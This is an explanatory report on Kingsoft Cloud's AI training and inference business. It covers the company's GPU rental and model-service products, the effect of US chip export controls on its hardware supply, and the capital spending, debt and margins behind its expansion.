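# Kingsoft Cloud's AI training and inference infrastructure

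## What is Kingsoft Cloud, and what does it sell to AI developers?

Kingsoft Cloud is a cloud computing company based in Beijing. It rents out computing power, storage and content delivery from its data centres, and it builds dedicated systems for customers such as hospitals, banks and government bodies. A growing part of its work is for AI. It rents out processors for training AI models, and it runs trained models for customers who pay by use. The company dates from 2012 and grew out of Kingsoft Corporation, a software group best known for the WPS Office suite and computer games. Its shares have traded on Nasdaq since 2020 and in Hong Kong since 2022.

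Kingsoft Corporation and Xiaomi, which makes phones and electric cars, are both shareholders in Kingsoft Cloud. In *金山软件公布2026年第三季度业绩* (2026), a sponsored article on the Caixin news site (财新网), Kingsoft Corporation calls Kingsoft Cloud an associate company, an accounting term for a business that a shareholder significantly influences but does not control. Kingsoft Corporation invested more in 2025 through a private placement alongside a wider share sale, according to Kingsoft Cloud's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). Kingsoft Cloud's head office is in Xiaomi's science park.

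Kingsoft Cloud (2025) listed Lei Jun, the founder of Xiaomi, as its chairman that November. He resigned from the board on 25 March 2026, according to Kingsoft Cloud's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), and Qu Heng joined it the same day. Zou Tao, previously vice chairman, is now chairman and acting chief executive. He is also chief executive of Kingsoft Corporation, one of Kingsoft Cloud's main shareholders.

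### The two segments

Kingsoft Cloud divides its revenue into two segments. Public cloud covers computing, storage and delivery that many customers rent from shared data centres. Enterprise cloud covers dedicated systems and the services around them. In 2025 public cloud brought in 6.63 billion yuan (about US$950 million) and enterprise cloud 2.93 billion. In the third quarter of 2026, public cloud revenue rose 57% from a year earlier to 2.76 billion yuan, while enterprise cloud revenue fell slightly to 721 million, according to 凤凰网财经's *金山云收入创5年最快增速，九个月负债多了142亿元，利息把利润吃掉了* (2026). Public cloud's share of revenue was 79% that quarter, up from 69% in 2025.

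Kingsoft Cloud reports its AI business as part of public cloud, not as a separate segment. The company called this business "intelligent computing cloud" in 2025 and now calls it AI cloud. It tracks AI cloud by gross billings, the amount it invoices to customers, which can differ from the revenue in its accounts. The company said AI cloud made up 61% of public cloud revenue in the third quarter, but it calculated this by dividing AI billings by public cloud revenue, so the percentage is a good approximation of AI's share, not an exact figure.

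Kingsoft Cloud's workforce is divided rather differently from its revenue. Of its 14,394 employees in June 2026, 12,107 worked in solution development and services and 1,114 in research and development, so by headcount it is still largely a services company.

### Training and inference as work for a data centre

Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, by running large amounts of data through it. Training a large model on one chip would take far too long, and the model usually would not fit in the chip's memory, so engineers split the job across hundreds or thousands of GPUs (graphics processing units, chips that do many calculations at once). In a common arrangement, each group of GPUs processes its own share of the data, calculates how the parameters should change, and combines its result with those of the other groups before the next step begins. This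 process often continues for weeks. Because each step depends on every group's result, the slowest machine holds up the whole cluster, and a slow network leaves expensive chips idle.

Faults matter for the same reason. If each server breaks down once in 1,000 days on average, a cluster of 500 will lose one about every two days, and a single loss can halt the whole job. Operators therefore save the model's state at regular intervals, so that when a machine fails they can replace it and restart from the last save. The shared storage has to write those saves quickly while also supplying training data to every machine.

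Inference means running a trained model to answer requests. A request may need only one server or part of one, and may finish in seconds. Inference is difficult because requests peak during working hours and drop at night, and users notice delays.

A language model typically generates its answer one token (a unit of text, often part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. This read takes about as long for one user as for a few dozen, so the serving software groups requests into batches. A bigger batch produces more tokens per second on the same chip but makes each user wait longer, and memory limits how many conversations fit at once. The operator has to find the largest batch that still meets its target for response time.

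Training and inference also divide commercial risk differently. A customer that rents a cluster to train a model generally pays for the whole cluster, whether or not it is in use. When customers pay by the token, the cloud company bears the cost of idle chips, so its margin depends on how heavily the chips are used. Zou said on the November 2026 earnings call that demand for inference is growing fast, according to ITBear科技资讯's transcript, *金山云 Kingsoft Cloud Holdings Limited 2026 年第三季度业绩电话会文字稿* (2026). That growth could bring in more customers while leaving Kingsoft Cloud to bear the cost of more of the idle time.

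### The products, from machines to agents

Kingsoft Cloud's most basic product is GPU servers for rent. A customer rents them singly or as a cluster, installs its own software and trains or runs whatever model it likes. Kingsoft Cloud owned about 102,900 servers of all kinds in June 2026 and leases more. It raised prices for AI computing products that month, according to 第一财经's *AI进化速递丨金山云上调AI算力相关产品服务价格* (2026). Ordinary processors and storage come with the GPUs, since AI developers need those too. Additions in the third quarter included storage for vectors, the lists of numbers that let software search text or images by meaning, according to 格隆汇's *三季度AI云账单收入同比大增115% 金山云助力AI应用加速规模化落地* (2026).

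Xinghong (星泓) is the software layer for customers who want to develop, train and run their own models without managing every server by hand. In the third quarter of 2026, Kingsoft Cloud added two functions to it for shared clusters, where free GPUs are often scattered across servers. For example, if eight servers have two free GPUs each, sixteen GPUs are idle, but a job that needs eight on one machine cannot start. Defragmentation packs small jobs together to free whole servers. Reservation for large jobs then keeps new jobs off those servers until the large job has enough of them to start. 格隆汇 did not report how much either function improves utilisation.

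StarFlow (星流) is for developers who don't want to manage GPUs. They call a hosted model through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. This kind of product is called Model-as-a-Service, or MaaS. In the first half of 2026, the company added models for speech recognition and speech generation and expanded its range of image and video models. According to Webull's *Kingsoft Cloud Hldgs Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), management also promotes neutrality between models, meaning that customers can pick the one they prefer. That sets it apart from rivals such as Alibaba, whose cloud arm also has the group's own models to promote, although Xiaomi develops models too.

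Star Origin AgentKit (星源) hosts agents, programs in which a model plans a task and carries it out using tools. Customers get a runtime for the agent and a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage if the agent runs faulty or hostile code. AgentKit also provides a store of reference knowledge and a memory that carries over between steps, as described in 智通财经's *金山云星流平台等产品技术升级推动AI云业务高速增长 金山云(03896)Q2整体营收创新高* (2026). In the third quarter the company added AgentKit Studio, a visual workbench where developers assemble agents, set the order of tasks and trace runs. An agent may call a model dozens of times for one task, so hosting agents also helps the company sell tokens.

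Galaxy Stack is a private-cloud version of the same software, for customers who are unwilling or not allowed to put their data in a shared data centre. In the first half of 2026, Kingsoft Cloud built StarFlow and security modules into it and tuned it for Chinese-made chips. Private installations fit the description of enterprise cloud better than public cloud, so the AI cloud figure probably leaves out some of the company's AI work.

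Kingsoft Cloud only recently divided training and model services between Xinghong and StarFlow, and descriptions from different dates conflict. In its annual report for 2025, the company presented StarFlow as a "turnkey AI training and inference platform" that managed a model from development onwards and included the model API as one service. In its interim results for the period to June 2026, it still credited StarFlow with improvements to training and fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on a narrower set of data). By November the company's range had three layers, which 财新网 lists as Xinghong at the bottom for training, StarFlow in the middle for model services and AgentKit on top.

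Kingsoft Cloud most likely split one platform in two, keeping the StarFlow name for the model API and putting the training tools under Xinghong. This reading is based on the product descriptions, and the company may have divided the platform somewhat differently. Not all inference moved to StarFlow, since Xinghong's Chinese label is still "training and inference platform". The label suggests that customers run their own models on Xinghong and call ready-made ones through StarFlow. The StarFlow name covered more in 2025, which matters when comparing it across the two years.

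### From an API call to a bill

A customer-service tool built on StarFlow, for example, would send it the customer's question and the developer's credentials. StarFlow manages access by permission, usage and model, according to 智通财经, so an employer could let one team use a costly model and limit another to a cheaper one.

The developer then chooses a model or, since the third quarter of 2026, lets an automatic router choose one. Kingsoft Cloud has not explained in detail how the router decides. Such systems usually weigh the difficulty of the request against price and current load, so that a simple question does not occupy the largest model.

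The request then joins others in a batch on a GPU server, and the model generates its answer. Work that can wait, such as labelling a million product reviews overnight, can go through a separate interface for batch inference, also new in the third quarter. An operator can run those jobs when the chips would otherwise be idle. The company's optional firewall for language models adds under 50 milliseconds per check and detects more than 99% of attacks, according to 格隆汇.

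Kingsoft Cloud announced throughput gains at this stage of up to about 150% for core models in the second quarter and up to 140% for several core models in the third. Both figures are best cases with no stated baseline, so they can't be multiplied to show that StarFlow's chips now do six times the work.

At the end, the system counts tokens. MaaS providers commonly count the tokens in the question and the answer separately, charge more for those in the answer, and set a different rate for each model. StarFlow's records by usage and model would support this kind of billing. Chinese cloud companies used to bill for processor cores, memory and storage. 产业家's *MaaS，到底给中国云厂商带来了什么？* (2026) likens that business to renting out property. The companies now increasingly report their growth in tokens.

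### How much customers use the model service

MaaS is still a small part of AI cloud. The most detailed figures come from *背靠小米金山生态，金山云的AI业务稳不稳？* (经济常识册, 2026), a column on the Sina Finance site, which puts MaaS at a high single-digit percentage of AI cloud revenue. According to the column, StarFlow offered about 160 outside models to about 300 customers in the third quarter of 2026, and daily token use in November was roughly three times what it had been three months earlier.

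These four numbers may be unreliable, because the column carries a notice that AI generated it from public information, and it cites no source for any of them. Its figures for total revenue, AI billings and operating profit do match the published results, which is mildly reassuring. Kingsoft Cloud's own statements are much vaguer. In an August statement, Kingsoft Cloud (2026) credited growth in AI billings to infrastructure services and MaaS together, without separating them. The text that Kingsoft Corporation supplied to 财新网 describes the scale of MaaS in the third quarter only as steady. That description is odd for a service whose usage was about to triple, but much of the increase may have come after the quarter ended in September, and revenue can grow much more slowly than token usage if customers choose cheap models.

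Kingsoft Cloud billed 1.68 billion yuan for AI cloud in the third quarter. If the 7% to 9% share is about right, it amounts to roughly 120 to 150 million yuan, or 40 to 50 million a month. Across 300 customers, that averages at most about half a million yuan each for the quarter, or around 2 million a year. By comparison, the 216 larger accounts that Kingsoft Cloud classes as premium public cloud customers brought in an average of 30.3 million yuan each in 2025. On this estimate, most of the AI business is still renting out machines.

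Another unconfirmed claim is that token revenue in April 2026 was 53 times January's. Even if April's revenue had already reached 50 million yuan, January's would have been less than 1 million, so the multiple mostly reflects how little the company was selling at the start of the year.

The growth rates also don't show how StarFlow compares with its competitors. Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud arm, reported in June 2026 that its Doubao models were handling more than 180 trillion tokens a day, according to 产业家. For StarFlow, the column gives only the tripling, not a daily total.

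## What computing hardware does it have, and how do US chip controls affect it?

Kingsoft Cloud discloses how many servers it has, but not how many GPUs. At the end of 2025 it had two data centres of its own and about 101,500 servers, according to its Hong Kong annual report, and by June 2026 it had about 102,900 servers. It leases space in other data centres, and it both buys and leases servers. A machine that stores backups and a machine with eight GPUs each count as one server. It is unclear whether the count includes leased servers. Kingsoft Cloud writes that it "owned" the servers in its Hong Kong reports, but only that it "had" them in its annual report to the US regulator.

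Kingsoft Cloud does not name its AI chips. In its US report, it describes two kinds of GPU server, one virtual and one "bare metal", meaning the customer gets the whole physical machine. It names the CPUs that its standard cloud servers support (Intel's sixth-generation Xeon and AMD's Turin) but no GPU.

The company does not disclose the size of any cluster it has built. The closest figure comes from its November 2024 earnings call, when Kingsoft Cloud (2024) said its network could support clusters of 10,000 nodes. A node is usually one server, often with eight GPUs, so 10,000 nodes would have about 80,000 GPUs. Even at 1 million yuan per server, that would cost 10 billion yuan, more than twice the company's 2024 capital expenditure. The figure is therefore what the network design allows rather than the size of an existing cluster.

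The company describes the location of its servers only as mainly in China. Management has mentioned a computing cluster built with telecom operators for public-sector customers in Shanghai, and a government cloud platform in Qingyang, a national computing hub in Gansu province. It gave no capacity for either.

### What the accounts suggest about GPU numbers

The accounts give indirect evidence of how many GPUs the company added in the first half of 2026. The book value of property and equipment rose from 10.095 billion yuan to 13.725 billion, while the server count rose by about 1,400. That is an increase of 2.6 million yuan (about US$380,000) per added server. Eight-GPU servers have sold in China for very roughly 1 to 3 million yuan, depending on the chip. The figures are therefore consistent with the company having added 1,400 of them, or about 11,000 GPUs, but they don't establish that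 it did.

The figures do not support that conclusion. Depreciation reduced the equipment's book value by about 1.77 billion yuan during the half-year, so the company must have added at least 5.4 billion yuan of equipment to end at 13.725 billion. Spread over 1,400 servers, that comes to 3.9 million yuan each, which is above the usual price range.

Retirements probably explain much of the gap, because 1,400 is the net increase in servers. If the company scrapped or sold 5% of its old servers in those six months, it would have needed about 6,500 new ones to reach the June total, and the average would drop to about 830,000 yuan per new server. Kingsoft Cloud reported a gain of 35 million yuan on disposals of property and equipment in the period, but did not say how many servers, if any, these included.

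The book value also includes network equipment and possibly machines that had arrived but were not yet running. It probably includes some leased servers too, since the company attributes part of its higher depreciation to them, and those servers may be missing from the count.

Kingsoft Cloud's purchases and newly leased assets together came to 6.24 billion yuan in the half-year, which sets a rough ceiling on how many GPUs it added. If all of that had gone on eight-GPU servers at 2 million yuan each, the company would have gained about 3,100 servers and 25,000 GPUs. At 1 million yuan each, both numbers would double. The true figure is lower because some of the money went on networks, storage and ordinary servers. The accounts are consistent with anything from several thousand to a few tens of thousands of new GPUs, and they don't identify the GPU model.

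### The US rules on selling chips to China

US export controls have largely determined which AI chips are available to Kingsoft Cloud. Since October 2022 the US Commerce Department has required a licence to sell the most advanced AI chips to China, and at first it generally refused such licences. Under the original rule, a chip needed a licence if it scored at least 4,800 on a measure of processing power (trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation) and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. Nvidia then made versions of its chips for China, the A800 and H800, with slower links between chips, which it could sell without a licence.

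In October 2023 the department closed that route by dropping the test of link speed. It also added a test of processing power relative to chip area, to stop companies from getting around the limit by combining many small chips. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had about 15% of the processing power of its H100. But its memory, which matters most for inference, was faster than the H100's, so the H20 was weak for training but fairly good for inference.

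The 2023 rule also applied to companies headquartered in China when they bought chips for use in most other countries. Kingsoft Cloud is registered in the Cayman Islands and has subsidiaries in Japan and the United States, but its head office is in Beijing. A Japanese subsidiary would therefore need a licence for the same chips.

US policy changed repeatedly in 2025:

- In January the outgoing Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. The Trump administration abandoned it in May, before most of it took effect.
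- In April the government told Nvidia that the H20 now needed a licence, which stopped sales.
- In July it said it would grant those licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to hand over 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China.
- In December President Trump said Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25%.

The Commerce Department put the December decision into a rule in January 2026. The department would consider applications case by case for chips within a limit that allowed Nvidia's H200 but excluded its newer B200. A laboratory in the United States had to test the chips first, and shipments of a chip to China could not exceed half the volume of that chip sold to US customers. Buyers also had to screen their users, which matters more to a cloud company than to most buyers because its customers run the chips.

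A US licence did not guarantee a sale, because the Chinese government had its own objections. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, which Nvidia denied. In September, the press reported that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip designed for China. Reports in January 2026 said first that Chinese customs was blocking the H200, and then that officials had cleared a few large internet companies to buy it.

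Renting computing abroad falls largely outside these rules, which govern the movement of chips rather than remote use of them. The main exception concerns military and weapons uses. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned cloud providers that they might need a licence if they knew a Chinese customer was training a model for such a purpose. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the department control remote access more generally, but the bill still needed the Senate's approval. As the rules stood then, Kingsoft Cloud could have rented time on advanced chips in Japan more easily than it could have bought them for its subsidiary there, but it has not reported renting any.

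After so many reversals in one year, these January 2026 terms are a poor guide to what a Chinese buyer could obtain by December. On its earnings calls in March and May 2026, Kingsoft Cloud's management did not mention the H200 or say whether the company had sought approval to buy it.

### What the company says about supply

In its US annual report, Kingsoft Cloud names export controls as a risk but does not describe any effect so far. It warns that the controls "may limit our ability to source necessary hardware" and that it could lose customers because of shortages. It also discusses the Entity List, a US register of organisations that suppliers need a licence to sell to. The company says it might face new restrictions in future, but does not say that it is on the list.

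A separate US rule, in force since January 2025, restricts American investment in Chinese companies that work on certain chips, quantum technologies and AI systems. Kingsoft Cloud believes the rule does not apply to it. If the rule did apply, the company would find it harder to raise money for servers, even if it could still buy the chips.

This part of the report is weak evidence about conditions in 2026. Companies write such warnings to protect themselves legally, and Kingsoft Cloud seems to have reused some of the text. For example, the report lists the US tariff on Chinese goods as 145% as of the report's date, although the US and China cut that rate in May 2025.

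On an earnings call in March 2026, Kingsoft Cloud's management said it had foreseen steep price rises for key components in the third quarter of 2025 and had stocked up in advance. It also said that demand from customers outside the Xiaomi and Kingsoft groups was extremely large, and that revenue from them would depend on how much computing the company could secure.

By May, Kingsoft Cloud had a long backlog of orders it could not fill, mainly because of limited supply, according to the transcript of its *KC Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). Liu Tao, a senior vice president, said a lack of computing resources was also limiting the token business. Li Yi, the chief financial officer, called supply chain capacity the main limit on capital spending in 2026.

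Nobody on that call blamed export controls for the backlog. Zou Tao said prices were rising for components, complete servers and other materials, which suggests a general shortage of hardware. US controls probably made the shortage worse by narrowing the choice of AI chips, but the company's statements do not show how much of the backlog comes from the controls and how much from high demand for servers across the market.

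The controls may also be connected to some earlier credit losses. In the second quarter of 2025, Kingsoft Cloud recorded losses on advance payments to suppliers for "certain servers", according to the results posted by Webull, which means it doubted it would recover the full value of those payments. The H20 ban began in the same quarter, and a supplier that could no longer get H20s might well have failed to deliver. But the company did not give that explanation, and suppliers fail to deliver for many reasons. It reversed some credit losses in the following quarter, possibly including these.

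Kingsoft Cloud both buys and leases servers. On the November 2025 call, Li said leasing opened up more supply channels and made it easier to match short and long contracts. Buying gave the company more control over delivery and over how it ran its clusters, and it did not have to share the profit with a supplier. Zou said the company tended to buy servers for large, dependable customers such as Xiaomi and lease them for smaller or younger companies, which reduced its risk if a customer left (Kingsoft Cloud, 2025). In March 2026, management said it would meet additional needs mainly by leasing.

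The controls still affect leased chips, since somebody has to bring them into China lawfully. But leasing lets Kingsoft Cloud use machines that other companies obtained earlier or on better terms. Zou said in May that some former competitors had become partners for this reason, as each had something the others lacked.

On the November 2026 call, Zou said that the interaction between technology, supply and demand, and regulation had become more complex, according to ITBear科技资讯. He did not specifically mention chip controls in that remark, and "regulation" could equally refer to Chinese rules. He added that short-term fluctuations would not change the industry's long-term potential.

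### Chinese-made chips

Chinese AI chips are the obvious alternative, and Kingsoft Cloud has worked with them mainly for Galaxy Stack, its private-cloud software. In March 2026 management said that Galaxy Stack could manage several types of GPU together and that the company had adapted it to Chinese technology throughout. In May it said it was working with an unnamed leading Chinese chip manufacturer on a complete system from chips to applications. It presented this as a way to meet demand for high security and control.

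Managing several types of chip is difficult. Most AI software was written for Nvidia's chips, and engineers usually have to adapt and retune a model before it runs well on another make. The scheduling software has to match each job to chips that can run it, and usually has to keep a training job on one type so that slower chips don't delay it. Inference is easier to divide among chip types, since each request can go to any group of chips that has a suitable copy of the model.

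Using chips from Huawei, the best-known Chinese maker of AI chips, also carries a legal risk. In May 2025 the US Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C or 910D chips could breach US rules, even in China, because Huawei had probably designed or made them with US technology and without the necessary licence. Kingsoft Cloud has more reason than most companies to take the warning seriously because it is listed on Nasdaq. It has not said whether it uses Ascend chips.

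Kingsoft Cloud has not said that it uses Chinese chips for much of the computing in its public AI cloud. The Chinese-chip projects it describes are private systems, where a government customer may require domestic hardware regardless of its speed. The company's Nvidia chips could plausibly include the A800, H800 and H20, judging by what was on the market as its AI business grew. It started that business in 2023, when the A800 and H800 were still on sale for part of the year, and expanded it in 2024, when the H20 was the main Nvidia training and inference chip legally available in China. The company has not confirmed using any of the three.

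## What does the AI business earn, and what does the expansion cost?

Kingsoft Cloud billed its AI customers 1.68 billion yuan (about US$250 million) in the third quarter of 2026, more than twice as much as a year earlier. The whole company made an operating profit of 47.9 million yuan that quarter, but interest of 205 million turned it into a net loss of 118 million. Kingsoft Cloud publishes no profit figure for AI cloud alone, so readers can only infer AI cloud's profitability from the whole company's accounts.

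### AI billings by quarter

| Quarter | AI gross billings (million yuan) | Growth on a year earlier | Ratio to public cloud revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2024 | – | over 100% | – |
| Q2 2024 | about 326 | over 100% | – |
| Q3 2024 | 362 | 6.9-fold | 31% |
| Q4 2024 | – | – | – |
| Q1 2025 | about 525 | – | about 39% |
| Q2 2025 | about 729 | about 124% | about 45% |
| Q3 2025 | 782 | 116% | 45% |
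| Q4 2025 | about 925 | – | about 49% |
| Q1 2026 | 998 | 90% | 50% |
| Q2 2026 | 1,327 | 82% | 56% |
| Q3 2026 | 1,683 | 115% | 61% |

Figures marked "about" are estimates based on the company's totals and growth rates. For example, Kingsoft Cloud (2026) reported 90% year-over-year growth in billings for the first quarter of 2026, so billings a year earlier were about 525 million yuan. The estimate for the fourth quarter of 2025 is that year's total of 2,961.7 million yuan minus the other three quarters. A dash marks a figure that can't be estimated this way.

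The last column is billings divided by recognised revenue, so it is not strictly a share. An invoice may include sales tax or cover a service the customer has yet to receive, so the ratio could in principle exceed 100%. Kingsoft Cloud distinguished billings from revenue less carefully in 2024, when it described the same 362 million yuan as both "AI revenue" and "AI gross billings" on its November call.

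If billings are close to revenue, AI accounted for about 90% of public cloud revenue growth in the year to the third quarter of 2026, and the rest of public cloud grew by only about 11%.

Some of the latest growth came from higher prices. Kingsoft Cloud raised its list prices in June 2026 and also repriced existing AI contracts. It has not said how much of the 115% came from higher prices and how much from additional computing.

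### What counts as capital expenditure

Kingsoft Cloud has published capital expenditure on at least three definitions:

| Period | Amount (million yuan) | What the figure includes |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 4,124.7 | Purchases, including those with third-party financing |
| 2025 | 4,994.3 | Purchases, including those with third-party financing |
| First half of 2025 | 4,945.6 | Purchases and leased assets |
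| First half of 2026 | 6,242.1 | Purchases and leased assets |
| Q3 2026 | about 6,200 | Cash payments only |

The annual figures show a rise of 21%, and the half-year figures show a rise of 26%. Each pair is comparable within itself, but the half-year figures include leased equipment that the annual figures evidently leave out. Subtracting the first half of 2025 from the full year would leave just 49 million yuan for the second half, which is implausibly little for a company whose AI billings were doubling.

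The cash figure for the third quarter understates how fast the company was adding equipment. The book value of its property and equipment rose from 13.7 billion yuan at the end of June to 20.7 billion at the end of September, even after about 1.2 billion of depreciation, so Kingsoft Cloud must have added about 8 billion yuan of equipment in three months. At least 2 billion of that was probably leased, or bought on credit and not yet paid for.

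Management's guidance for 2026 was 15 to 20 billion yuan. The first-half figure plus the third-quarter estimate comes to about 14 billion by the end of September, close to the bottom of that range.

### How a server passes through the accounts

Suppose Kingsoft Cloud buys a server for 2 million yuan and expects to use it for five years. The company pays the full amount upfront as capital expenditure but spreads the cost over five years as depreciation of 400,000 yuan a year, which reduces gross profit. If it borrowed the money at 4%, it also pays 80,000 yuan of interest in the first year. Operating profit excludes interest, so a company can report an operating profit and still lose money.

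Leasing a server can lead to almost the same costs as buying it. Under a finance lease, the company records the server as an asset and the future payments as a debt, much as if it had bought the server on credit. The company pays no cash on the first day, so the server does not appear in cash capital expenditure. Depreciation and interest then follow much as they would for a purchase. Repayments of the debt itself count as financing, so they reduce neither operating cash flow nor profit.

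Shorter rentals usually count as operating leases, with the rent treated as an ordinary running cost. According to 凤凰网财经, Kingsoft Cloud attributed its higher depreciation to both newly bought and newly leased equipment, which suggests that many of its server leases are finance leases.

This treatment makes EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation) an unhelpful measure of profit here, because it leaves out most of the cost of owning servers. In the third quarter of 2025, Kingsoft Cloud's adjusted EBITDA was 826.6 million yuan, or 33% of revenue, according to Alpha Spread's *Kingsoft Cloud Holdings Ltd*. Its adjusted operating profit was 15.4 million yuan. One-off income also raised the EBITDA figure, and management expected a margin of about 20% for the year.

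### Profit and loss in the third quarter of 2026

Revenue rose by about 1 billion yuan from a year earlier, to 3.48 billion. Depreciation and amortisation (the equivalent of depreciation for assets such as software) rose by 580 million, to 1.23 billion, and other costs of providing the services rose by roughly 260 million. As a result, gross profit rose by about 160 million yuan, and the gross margin was almost unchanged at 15.5%, compared with 15.4% the previous year.

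Depreciation has grown much faster than revenue for at least two years. It was 297.5 million yuan in the third quarter of 2024, or 16% of revenue, and the finance chief at the time attributed the increase mainly to new GPU servers. Depreciation rose to 26% of revenue a year later and 35% in the third quarter of 2026. The gross margin hardly changed over those two years, so other costs, such as data-centre space, bandwidth and staff, must have fallen by a similar amount relative to revenue.

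This suggests AI cloud does not yet earn a much better gross margin than the company's older business. If it did, the overall margin should have risen as AI billings went from 31% to 61% of public cloud revenue. Weaker margins elsewhere could be hiding an improvement in AI, but the company doesn't publish the figures needed to check this.

Operating expenses fell by 6.4% to about 490 million yuan, mainly because of lower staff costs and share-based pay, although provisions for customers who might not pay increased. These expenses fell from about 21% of revenue to about 14%. The lower expenses and higher gross profit turned an operating loss of 145 million yuan into an operating profit of 47.9 million.

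The company prefers to cite its adjusted operating margin, which excludes share-based pay and some other items. That margin was 4.4%, a record according to 财新网. The unadjusted margin was 1.4%, up from the second quarter's 0.7%, which was Kingsoft Cloud's first positive operating margin according to Pulse 2.0's *Kingsoft Cloud*.

Interest expense was more than four times the operating profit. It rose from 154 million yuan in the first quarter of 2026 to 167 million in the second and 205 million in the third. The net loss for the third quarter was 118 million yuan, compared with 7.8 million a year earlier.

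That comparison understates the company's progress because a one-off subsidy had helped the 2025 result. Operating profit less interest, which excludes the subsidy, improved from a loss of about 282 million yuan in the third quarter of 2025 to a loss of about 157 million in the third quarter of 2026.

### Who paid for the new servers?

Li Yi, the chief financial officer, said that operating cash flow covered almost 100% of the 6.2 billion yuan of cash capital expenditure in the third quarter. Operating cash flow was indeed 6.195 billion yuan, up from 1.717 billion a year earlier. But total liabilities rose from 17.4 billion yuan to 31.7 billion in the first nine months of 2026, which suggests that the company was not paying for its servers out of profit.

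The explanation is probably in the operating cash flow itself, which was about 1.8 times the quarter's revenue, more than ordinary business can produce. Adding depreciation and other non-cash costs back to the net loss gives only about 1.2 billion yuan. The other 5 billion must have come mainly from timing, such as customers paying early or Kingsoft Cloud paying its own bills late.

Paying its bills late could explain only part of it. The company's running costs for the quarter, apart from depreciation, were about 2.2 billion yuan, so even if it had paid no staff, landlords or network operators for three months, some 2.8 billion would remain unexplained. Unpaid bills for servers don't explain the rest, because they normally affect the investing part of the cash-flow statement. Collecting old debts probably doesn't either, since the amount customers owed rose from 1.74 billion yuan to 2.26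 billion over the nine months.

Customer prepayments are the most likely source. A prepayment counts as operating cash when it arrives and as a liability until the company provides the service, so Li's statement can be consistent with the rise in liabilities. Large prepayments would suggest strong demand, and they may cost less than bank loans. But as Kingsoft Cloud provides the prepaid services, it would record revenue without receiving new cash, and its operating cash flow could fall sharply unless new customers also pay in advance.

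The breakdown of liabilities fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. These are the increases over the nine months, calculated from the balances that 凤凰网财经 reported:

- Bank and other borrowings rose by 2.4 billion yuan, to 8.8 billion.
- Amounts due to related parties rose by 2.5 billion, to 5.4 billion.
- Other non-current liabilities, meaning long-term obligations outside the main categories, rose by 4.8 billion, to 7.4 billion.
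- The remaining liabilities rose by about 4.6 billion. They probably include unpaid supplier bills, shorter-term prepayments and some leases.

The results announcement did not identify the related parties or explain the other non-current liabilities, which could include long-term customer prepayments and lease debts. Xiaomi is an obvious candidate for some of the related-party money because it has lent and leased to the company before.

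The interest bill also suggests that Kingsoft Cloud has substantial debts besides its borrowings. At the third-quarter pace, it would pay about 820 million yuan in interest a year, or 9% of those borrowings. Large Chinese companies usually borrow from banks at much lower rates. Leases and related-party loans probably account for much of the difference. Accounting rules can also require a company to record interest on money that customers pay long before they receive a service.

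Shareholders contributed little of the new money in 2026. Kingsoft Cloud had sold new shares in 2025, some of them to Kingsoft Corporation, mainly to pay for AI infrastructure. But shareholders' equity fell from 9.31 billion yuan to 8.79 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so there was no sign of another large sale. Liabilities rose from about 65% of total assets to 78%.

### The case for the expansion

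The best evidence in favour of the expansion is the fall in operating expenses relative to revenue. Kingsoft Cloud needs roughly the same management and research staff whether it runs 10,000 GPUs or 30,000, so most of any additional gross profit can go towards interest. At its third-quarter gross margin, the company would need revenue of about 4.5 billion yuan a quarter to cover operating expenses and interest, if both stayed the same. That is 29% more than its third-quarter revenue, and revenue grew by 40% in the previous year. The calculation is weakest in assuming that interest stays the same, since it has risen every quarter in 2026.

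A higher gross margin would have the same effect without more sales. At 20%, third-quarter revenue would have covered operating expenses and interest. Kingsoft Cloud said repricing existing AI contracts was the main reason its gross margin improved from the second quarter to the third. Customers who accept a higher price on an existing contract presumably have few alternatives. But so far, higher prices have little more than kept pace with depreciation, and customers will probably ask for reductions if computing capacity becomes easier to find.

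On the November 2025 call, management also said that margins should improve as inference grows, because inference typically earns more than training, according to Quartr's *Kingsoft Cloud (KC) Q3 2025 earnings summary*. This is plausible if the company can keep its servers busy, since many customers can share one server for inference, and a chip that is too slow to train a new model may still run a smaller one well. But the gross margin has barely moved in the year since, so the improvement is still a forecast.

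Demand appears to be broad as well as strong. AI billings to customers outside the Xiaomi and Kingsoft groups rose 120% in the third quarter, according to 中金在线's *华泰证券：港股短期密集压力或已接近峰值 金山云的业绩拐点正被看见* (2026), which lists internet platforms, AI laboratories and robotics companies among the customers. The article is promotional and treats the quarter as a turning point for the company.

### The case against

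The equipment that Kingsoft Cloud has already bought will raise its costs further. Third-quarter depreciation and amortisation came to about 7% of the average book value of its equipment. At that rate, the 20.7 billion yuan of equipment it held at the end of September would add nearly 1.5 billion yuan to costs each quarter, about 250 million more than in the third quarter. That increase is five times the third quarter's operating profit. The new servers will also bring in revenue, and some had probably earned little by September, but the company has to fill their capacity quickly.

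The servers may also lose value faster than Kingsoft Cloud is depreciating them. Depreciation depends on an estimate of each machine's useful life, and newer chips usually do the same work for less money and electricity. If servers expected to last five years lasted only four, annual depreciation would be 25% higher. On third-quarter figures, that would add up to about 300 million yuan a quarter, enough to turn the operating profit into a substantial loss. The price rises of 2026 suggest that older machines were holding their value well, but that may depend on the shortage of new ones.

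Debt makes both of these risks more serious, because Kingsoft Cloud has to make interest and lease payments whether or not customers renew. The company prefers to lease servers for smaller customers, but this reduces the risk only if its leases end at about the same time as the customers' contracts.

Kingsoft Cloud's Hong Kong shares closed at 3.14 Hong Kong dollars on 24 November 2026, before that evening's third-quarter results, down about 43% from 5.51 at the end of 2025. 中金在线's *业绩与股价的反差 在金山云这份三季报能找到答案吗？* (2026) attributes the fall to a wider change in how the market values AI companies, with investors asking when hardware will produce profit and cash. This article is also favourable to the company, but its explanation is plausible. The shares traded at about one times expected annual revenue, less than half their historical average.

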